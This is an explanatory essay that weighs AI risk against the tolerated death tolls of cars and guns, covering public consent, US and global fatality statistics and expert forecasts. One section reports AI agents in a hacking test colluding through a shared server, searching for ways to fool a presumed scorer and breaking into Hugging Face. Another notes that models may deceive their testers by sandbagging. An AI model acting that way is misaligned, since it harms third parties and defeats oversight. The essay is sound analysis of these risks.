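# AI risk compared with the accepted risks of cars and weapons, and the question of public consent

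## The argument from cars and weapons to AI

Cars and guns kill many people every year, and most societies allow both, under rules about who may use them and how. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this fact, because some of the people who build AI warn that it could kill far more people. Some conclude that a society that lives with cars and weapons has no good reason to refuse AI. Others reply that no other industry is allowed to treat the public as AI companies do, and that the companies should stop.

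The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the permissive view in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the website of his firm, a16z, on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023). He writes that every new technology that matters has set off a "moral panic", a contagious fear that it will destroy the world or society, and he lists electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet as examples. He grants that many technologies have done harm, often the same ones that did a great deal of good, and that a panic may start from a legitimate worry. But he objects that panic inflates the worry and makes serious problems harder to deal with.

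Four nonprofit groups took the other side when they sued five AI companies in November 2026. They argued in their complaint that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, least of all products that could kill everyone (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The debate is mostly about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Critics, including the plaintiffs in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), allege that these models give more people the means to make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks, and that later models could permanently escape human control and even cause human extinction.

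### The basic terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, meaning injury or loss. Risk combines the chance of that harm with how bad it would be. Black ice, for example, is a hazard that poses almost no risk on a closed road but a high risk on a motorway at rush hour. If a driver skids on it and breaks a leg, the broken leg is the harm.

An accident is harm nobody intended, as when a kitchen knife slips and cuts the cook. Misuse is harm a user intended, as when someone stabs a neighbour with the knife. Autonomous harm comes from an AI system's own unrequested actions. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to find him a cheap flight, and the assistant breaks into a stranger's airline account to spend the stranger's points. No person intended that, so it resembles an accident, but the system carried out a coherent series of steps that nobody had asked for. Swenson mentions a real case from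 July 2026, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own.

A third party is a person exposed to a technology's risk who does not make, sell or use it, such as a woman walking to a bus stop beside a busy road. According to *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026), cars kill roughly 39,000 people in the United States each year, about 7,000 of them pedestrians. An imposed risk is one that a person's choice places on someone else who has not agreed to it. A driver who reads messages at the wheel imposes a risk on the woman at the roadside and on a passenger asleep in the back, but the passenger is not a third party because he is using the car.

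Individual risk is the chance that a technology kills a given person in a stated period, usually a year. Societal risk is the chance that it causes a disaster that kills many people at once. A hypothetical town of 10,000 people lies below a dam. If the dam has a one in 100,000 chance of bursting in any year, and would drown everyone in the town, each resident's individual risk is one in 100,000. If the town's roads expose each resident to the same individual risk, they would kill about one person every ten years, mostly in separate accidents. The dam would probably stand for centuries without hurting anyone, but if it burst, it would kill all 10,000 residents at once.

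Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For the dam, that is 1/100,000 × 10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year, the same as for the roads. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) applies this calculation to AI. A model with one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this result serious weight but does not treat it as decisive on its own, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

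### The permissive argument

Andreessen brings up the car to show that people have panicked before. He does not argue from road deaths, and he makes no claim that anyone consented to anything. It takes more steps than he supplies to get from the comparison to a permission to put people at risk. With those steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Society knowingly tolerates many deaths from cars and weapons for the sake of their benefits.
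2. What society knowingly tolerates for a benefit is acceptable.
3. AI's risk is no worse, relative to its benefit, than the risk of cars and weapons.
4. The public has consented to AI as it did to cars and weapons.

Therefore AI companies may impose AI's risk on the public.

The claim about tolerance is a factual claim about which risks people live with. It doesn't by itself show that those risks are acceptable, meaning that people have good reason to allow them. The second premise connects tolerance to acceptability.

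A classroom puzzle shows why people find that step tempting. According to Wittasek, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask first-year law students whether they would accept a gift from a malevolent god. The god would make life more pleasant but kill a thousand randomly chosen young people a year. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile. A student who can find no difference has to either condemn the car or accept the gift, and the permissive argument depends on people accepting the gift. Wittasek, a fire protection engineer who takes no side on whether the warnings about AI are right, makes the same point to his readers. He writes that they "have already said yes" to the car, though anyone who heard it described only by its deaths would turn it down.

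The argument compares AI with older technologies by the ratio of benefit to harm, so AI could be much more dangerous than the car and still be acceptable if it did proportionately more good. Andreessen's a16z essay addresses both benefit and harm. He expects AI to extend human intelligence into everything from new medicines to climate change, and he calls developing it a moral obligation to our children and our future. He considers it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill humanity. He says AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also denies that it will ruin society with harmful output, cause mass unemployment or bring crippling inequality.

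Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful scholarly case for grouping AI with older inventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They reject the tendency of both utopians and doomsayers to treat AI as something like a separate species. Their position lends support to comparing AI with cars and weapons, but concluding that AI's risks should be permitted takes much more argument.

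Leading members of the American government have made cruder versions of Andreessen's argument that worry about AI is panic. In September 2026 President Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" (Global News, 2026, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*). That same month, Vice President JD Vance rejected calls to slow AI development and told Americans that they "should not be scared", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

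Andreessen gives the least support for the premise about consent. The closest he comes is in the a16z essay, where he says that the makers of cars, radios and mobile phones have every reason to cut prices until the whole world can buy them, and that AI companies will do the same. To find consent in this, a reader would have to assume that people who buy and use a product have agreed to its dangers. The premise still matters, because without it the argument would show at most that AI's risk is worth taking, and would leave open who may decide to take it on everyone's behalf.

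Weapons come into the argument mainly through misuse, the only one of the five AI dangers on Andreessen's list that he accepts. He concedes that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, since any technology can be used for good or bad, a property called dual use. But breaking into the Pentagon's computers, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so he argues that the state should prevent and punish those acts and use AI for defence, rather than restrict AI. Defenders of private gun ownership reason in much the same way. Andreessen also thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI, unlike plutonium, consists of knowledge that anyone can pick up from free courses and open software.

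Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. In July 2023 he likened AI to cars and nuclear weapons, Fortune (2023) reported. "We didn't ban cars", he wrote, and he listed what people did instead: speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving. These are all rules that people had to devise because of the car, whereas Andreessen sees no need for new laws. Gates has since grown more worried. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) describes a memo he wrote that August, in which he warns of unprecedented cyber and biological risks and of systems that people may struggle to control.

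### The restrictive argument

The case against the companies is shorter:

1. Makers of other dangerous products must show that the products are safe before releasing them.
2. AI companies put everyone at risk without having shown that their models are safe.

Therefore AI companies should stop until they can show it.

The argument rests on an unstated assumption that AI companies owe the public whatever other industries owe it. The medicines industry is the obvious model. A drug company has to test a new medicine and satisfy a regulator before selling it, even if the drug might have done a great deal of good in the meantime.

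The plaintiffs of November 2026 want a conditional freeze on frontier models, lasting until guardrails and public accountability are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes an earlier, smaller-scale request, which asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate safety measures it had itself called for.

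Häggström gives the fullest version of the argument, beginning with an example. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift ahead of them. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who at the time of writing had yet to release GPT-5. Häggström admits that the cases differ. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model brings catastrophe. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since a useful AI model is worth much more than five minutes and eight billion lives much more than four. Unlike Altman, the driver also asked first. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason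 for restraint than the driver had.

Häggström also cites weapons, but as a precedent for recklessness. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead, yet the written report on the question ends by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. That report describes the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and says the risks need more research, and OpenAI released the model.

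People inside the AI industry have themselves said that everyone is at risk. In May 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wittasek looked for a company in older dangerous industries, from steam boilers to aircraft, that had started by warning the public about its own product, and found none. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is unpersuaded and worries more about what some people will do to others with AI's help.

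AI companies test their models before release, so the charge that they have not shown the models to be safe needs some defence. Häggström uses the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, as his example. OpenAI's staff graded each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The worst of the four grades became the model's overall grade, which determined whether OpenAI could release the model under its own rules.

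He concedes that no model released by August 2025 had caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. A clever enough model might also deceive its testers, for instance by pretending to be less capable than it is, so they can trust the results only if they already know the model is honest. Testing also requires running the model, which is itself unsafe if the model is good at manipulating people.

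The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Häggström puts the present risk of existential catastrophe well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute the figure, but he thinks developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. In the a16z essay, Andreessen places the burden on the people raising the alarm. He calls their position unscientific, asks what testable hypothesis they have and what would falsify it, and complains that the only answer he gets is that nobody can prove the catastrophe won't happen.

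## How many people cars and guns kill, and whom

The permissive argument starts from the deaths that societies already tolerate. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

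The world total is an estimate, and other researchers put it higher. Van Der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues (2026) estimated 1.34 million road deaths in 2023 in *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023*, as HealthDay (2026) reported. They describe the lack of reliable data as a key barrier to progress.

American figures are firmer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 the year before (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). It estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

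Guns kill more Americans than cars do. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* reports 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, based on death certificates collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Suicides made up 62% of them and homicides 35%.

### Risk per person and risk per mile

The United States has about 342 million people and had 36,640 road deaths in 2025, so the average American's risk of dying on the road that year was about 1 in 9,300. The same calculation for US gun deaths gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700. Among the world's 8.2 billion people, the average yearly risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 7,100 using WHO's count of deaths, or about 1 in 6,000 using the higher estimate of 1.34 million.

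Road safety agencies more often divide deaths by distance travelled. The US rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025 and fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. The deaths include pedestrians and cyclists, but the distance covers only motor vehicles. At the 2025 rate, 9,100 cars that each travel 10,000 miles in a year would account for one expected death.

Deaths per person and deaths per mile can change by quite different amounts. Between 1975 and 2024, US road deaths fell by 44% per person and 64% per mile, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The rate per mile fell further because Americans drove more, with the total rising from 1.3 trillion miles in 1975 to 3.3 trillion in 2024, according to *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). In 2020,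 the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% less than in 2019 but road deaths rose by 7%, so the rate jumped from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles.

The death rate per mile measures how many people die for a given amount of travel, which is the benefit people get from cars. It is a poor measure of the danger a person lives with, and even someone who never drives faces some. Risk per person is more useful for a comparison with AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a mile.

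### Who dies on the roads

More than half of the people who die on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, according to WHO. Nearly a third of all deaths are motorcyclists, who chose to ride a motor vehicle. That leaves at least a sixth of the total, or close to 200,000 people a year, who were on foot or on a bicycle.

In the United States, 6,732 pedestrians died in 2025, 505 fewer than in 2024, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*. That is 18% of all US road deaths and an individual risk of about 1 in 51,000. A little over a thousand cyclists die each year. Their deaths rose by about 4% in 2025 while pedestrian deaths fell by 8%, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

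The 1 in 51,000 figure is only a rough guide to the risk that cars impose on third parties. Most American pedestrians also benefit from cars, because they drive or ride in them on other days. But the figure leaves out everyone who dies inside a car because of somebody else's driving. In older US data, 42% of people killed on the roads were not drivers, according to Science Serving Society's *Overview of traffic fatalities*.

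Drivers' choices affect how much danger other people face. A pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50 km/h, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Road injuries are the leading cause of death worldwide for people aged 5 to 29, many of whom are too young to drive.

Low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO, which works out to nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries. Van Der Lubbe and colleagues attribute the disparity to inadequate roads, vehicle standards, enforcement and care after a crash. The Star (2026), reporting on the same research, said better trauma care alone could save more than 200,000 lives a year in these countries. WHO also reports that road deaths fell 36% in its European region and rose 17% in its African region, widening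 the gap between them.

Wealth doesn't fully explain why road death rates differ between countries, though. *Motor Vehicle Crash Prevention* (2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the US rate per person is much higher than that of many other high-income countries.

### Who dies from guns

Most Americans killed by guns shoot themselves. Of the 44,447 who died from gunshots in 2024, 27,593 died by suicide and 15,364 by homicide. Another 636 deaths involved law enforcement, 450 were accidents and 404 had undetermined circumstances.

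The average person's risk of dying in a gun homicide is about 1 in 22,000, a little under half the risk of dying in a road crash. This is the closest figure to the risk that gun users impose on other people, but it is inexact because it includes some victims who owned guns themselves. It also leaves out people who killed themselves with a gun that a parent or partner had bought, and who had not chosen to have one in the home.

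Children had the least say in accepting the risk from guns. According to PhillyVoice (2026), guns killed 2,214 Americans aged 1 to 17 in 2024 and were the leading cause of death in that age group for the fifth year in a row.

Gun homicides fell by 27% between 2021 and 2024, while gun suicides reached a record. Suicides by all methods hardly changed in 2025, at 48,789, according to provisional figures in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

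Gun and road death rates vary widely by state. Pew Research Center reports age-adjusted rates of 28.0 gun deaths per 100,000 people in Mississippi and 3.7 in Hawaii in 2024. Road deaths per mile vary less. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 1.59 deaths per 100 million miles in New Mexico to 0.47 in Rhode Island.

Places with similar rates of gun death can also expose people to very different dangers. Wyoming had 23.4 gun deaths per 100,000 people, of which 19.7 were suicides. The District of Columbia had 19.7 gun deaths per 100,000, of which 18.0 were homicides. A District resident who doesn't own a gun therefore faces far more danger from other people's guns than a Wyoming resident does.

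The United States had 13.2 gun deaths per 100,000 people in 2023, compared with 45.8 in Venezuela and 40.4 in El Salvador. The rates in Britain and Japan are well under one.

### The fall in deaths per mile

Driving was once much more dangerous than it is now. FHWA's series begins in 1900, when 36 Americans died on the roads, and the death rate per mile peaked in 1909. The table's figures come from FHWA, except those for 2025, which come from NHTSA.

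| Year | US road deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2,144 | 2.08 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

The US death rate per mile driven in 2025 was about one-fortieth of the 1909 rate. At the 1909 rate, the same amount of driving in 2025 would have killed about 1.5 million Americans, more than now die each year on all the world's roads. The earliest rates are uncertain because nobody was yet estimating national mileage in 1913, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. But the fall is far too large to be explained by errors in the early mileage figures.

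The number of deaths rose for decades, to a peak of 55,600 in 1972, because traffic grew faster than the risk per mile fell. The death rate also rose at times, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966 and from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021.

### What made driving safer

By 1960, the death rate per mile had fallen 89% from its 1909 peak. The federal vehicle standards that get much of the credit for the decline only began to take effect in 1968. Researchers know much more about the causes of the later decline because they have better records of it.

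*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, is the most detailed attempt to separate those causes. Between 1960 and 2012, annual deaths of people inside cars, pickups, SUVs and vans fell from 28,183 to 21,696 while the distance they travelled quadrupled, so deaths per mile fell by 81%. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology reduced the risk by 56%, and that everything else reduced the remaining risk by 57%, leaving about 19% of the original risk.

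Kahane based the figure for vehicles on NHTSA's evaluations of individual features, such as air bags and stronger door locks. Evaluators typically compared deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a model gained the feature. Kahane then identified which features each vehicle in the fatal crash records had and estimated how many more people would have died without them. He arrived at 613,501 lives saved over the whole period.

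Seat belts account for 329,715 of those lives, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Kahane's measure of vehicle safety improved abruptly only once, between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to wear the belts their cars had contained for years. So his 56% for "vehicle technology" is due in good part to laws and changed habits.

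The remaining 57% is harder to break down, because Kahane calculated it as whatever vehicle technology did not explain. It includes several things:

- **Roads.** Engineers marked the edges of curves, improved lighting, put barriers between opposing lanes and installed poles that break away when a car hits them. CDC credits these changes with rapid results: by 1970 death rates were falling both per person and per mile.
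- **Drink-driving.** The share of road deaths that involved an alcohol-impaired driver fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. Between 1982 and 2001, the decline in drinking and driving probably saved about 150,000 American lives, somewhat more than the rise in belt use did over the same years.
- **Medical care.** Ambulances arrived sooner, and surgeons could save people with worse injuries. Kahane gives no separate figure for this. Gains are still possible: giving blood before a patient reaches hospital cuts deaths among severely bleeding trauma patients by 37%, according to NHTSA.
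- **Changes in who drives, and where.** Much of the improvement came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, more women drove to work and people moved to cities. Nobody had to learn anything about safety for these changes to save lives.

After 1983, safer vehicles and seat belts accounted for most of the measured fall in risk. Kahane's index of vehicle risk, which starts at 100, fell from 87 to 44 between 1983 and 2012, while his index for all other factors fell only from 51 to 43. He warns that an ageing population of drivers and the growth of outer suburbs may have hidden gains from safer roads and less drunk driving.

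A later set of studies, in NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, estimates that the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. That includes about 40,000 in 2019, when 36,355 people died, so the toll that year might have been twice as high without the standards. NHTSA was assessing its own rules, and nobody can observe prevented deaths directly. But the estimates are based on real crashes involving vehicles with and without each feature, which is better evidence than a falling trend alone.

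### Learning from crashes

This kind of learning depends on counting many separate accidents. Since 1975 the US government has recorded every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. By the time of Kahane's study, NHTSA had used crash data to produce 82 evaluations of safety standards and related technologies.

Electronic stability control, which helps stop a car from skidding, and curtain air bags were both on sale by 2002. NHTSA had to leave them out of its 2004 estimate of lives saved because vehicles with these features had not yet been on the road long enough to provide the crash data needed for a statistical analysis.

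Large numbers also make real changes easy to distinguish from chance. If road deaths were independent of one another, a yearly total of 36,640 would typically vary by about 190, its square root, through chance alone. The actual variation is somewhat larger because some crashes kill several people, but the fall of 2,614 deaths between 2024 and 2025 is still far too big to be due to chance.

Each car crash kills only a few people, so everyone else can still redesign the car or change the law. Most gun deaths also happen in separate events. Mass shootings, even when defined broadly as attacks in which someone shoots at least four people, killed 510 Americans in 2024, about 1% of all gun deaths.

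Keeping good records of deaths doesn't guarantee progress in reducing them. The CDC's online records of gun deaths go back to 1968, and they show that the gun suicide rate in 2024 was 7.6 per 100,000 people, almost the same as the 1977 peak of 7.7.

Rare disasters leave no such record. The hypothetical dam above the town of 10,000, with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, has a 99.9% chance of lasting a century, and a dam ten times as dangerous has a 99% chance. Engineers who only watched the two dams for a hundred years would probably see neither burst and would have almost no idea which was safer.

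## The harm AI has done and the harm it might do

No government publishes a yearly count of the people AI has killed. The evidence of harm so far comes from news reports, court filings and a few investigations, which document very few deaths compared with the 1.16 million a year on the world's roads. Some forecasts of future harm include human extinction.

### The recorded harm

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of cases, takes them from news reports. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the database valuable but point out that it inherits the biases of news coverage. News outlets report a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot, but not a clerk's bad decision based on a chatbot's wrong summary.

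Most public information about deaths linked to chatbots comes from families' lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product. Legal complaints contain one side's allegations, so counting them would not give the number of deaths chatbots caused.

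The harm from fraud and cyberattacks is better documented. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The total cost is uncertain but large. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) first planned to call any loss above $10 billion catastrophic in their survey of AI experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They raised the threshold to $100 billion because some of the risks on their list were already costing more than $10 billion a year.

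AI accidents can be almost invisible. Epic, which makes hospital software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If any patients died because of a missed warning, their death certificates would probably list only sepsis as the cause.

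Road deaths are much easier to count than harm from AI. Police attend a fatal crash and a federal database records it, but nobody has a duty to report most AI incidents. Compulsory reporting is one of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor want. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they complain that the US government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the AI debate support.

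Causes are also harder to establish. A crash usually has an obvious physical cause, but a suicide rarely has a single one. Social media has the same problem, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it does.

Even a perfect count of deaths would have to be divided by some measure of use to give a rate. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The same number of deaths could therefore look very different as a rate per user than as a rate per hour of use.

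The small number of recorded deaths is therefore weak evidence that AI is safer than cars, but better evidence that AI does not yet cause nearly as many deaths, since a million extra deaths a year would be hard to miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest recorded case of autonomous harm took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the three researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the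 third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

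OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders there that other agents could see. It used a folder's name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were exchanging messages this way, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

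The agents soon worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool one.

That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server disclose files, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code there. Of the 533 agents already on the message board, over 90% joined the attack and at least one declined. The attackers reached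 private databases and code. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the other agents.

Most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Its account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were behind it, according to Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026).

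The incident would add nothing to a death toll because nobody died, but the agents harmed third parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal. They took over the customer's rented computing environment and used it as a base for the attack. The attack came soon after a warning. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the same kind of internal server and were leaving each other messages on it. OpenAI investigated after an outage on 4 July, paused some tests, wiped the server and restarted on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board within about a day.

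The test made this behaviour more likely, because its whole purpose was hacking and OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, investigated seven agreed questions and let the company redact confidential material. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the transcripts, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

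One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Lawfare was more sceptical of how OpenAI presented the episode, arguing that the company did not stage the break-in but turned a crisis into something close to a product demonstration.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe from which researchers could calculate a rate, so they ask experts for their judgement. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 participants completed all three rounds.

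The list contained 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

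| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. With new safeguards, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

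A risk could count as catastrophic in these figures if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy, so the figures are not chances of mass death. An expert worried about the concentration of power might have had no deaths in mind. Road crashes kill more than a million people worldwide every year, so the threshold for deaths is also lower than it sounds.

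Adding the percentages together would also be wrong, because the risks overlap. The survey had no question about how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. Only 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, while other respondents volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than experts in general, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they counted only events that kill at least 800 million people, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the choice of experts.

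### Where individual estimates come from

In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but he did not specify what that would involve or when it might happen. A year later, his colleague Evan Hubinger was more precise, estimating a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

The computer scientist Cal Newport responded the day after Hubinger and other Anthropic employees spoke out. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build AI far too capable for humans to control, or whether it is possible, and that many technical breakthroughs would have to come first. Anyone who agrees with him would put the chance of extinction by this route in the next few years close to zero. The philosopher Dan Williams is less dismissive,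 and points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect seriously.

None of these people reached their number the way a road safety agency does. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of many similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the composition of the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

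Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected gaps in the astronomers' knowledge that further measurements could fill. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events whose outcome isn't yet settled. They compare the asteroid to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions. They call misalignment a speculative risk because its true chance may be zero and research could help show whether it is.

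### Comparing expected deaths

A forecast can be compared with a death toll by converting it to expected deaths. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths, for a model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, is about the number of people who die on the world's roads in two and a half days. To match a year of road deaths, the annual chance of extinction would have to be about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,100 (1.16 million deaths ÷ 8.2 billion people). That equals the average person's yearly risk of dying on the road, since each person's risk of dying in an event that kills everyone is the chance that the event happens.

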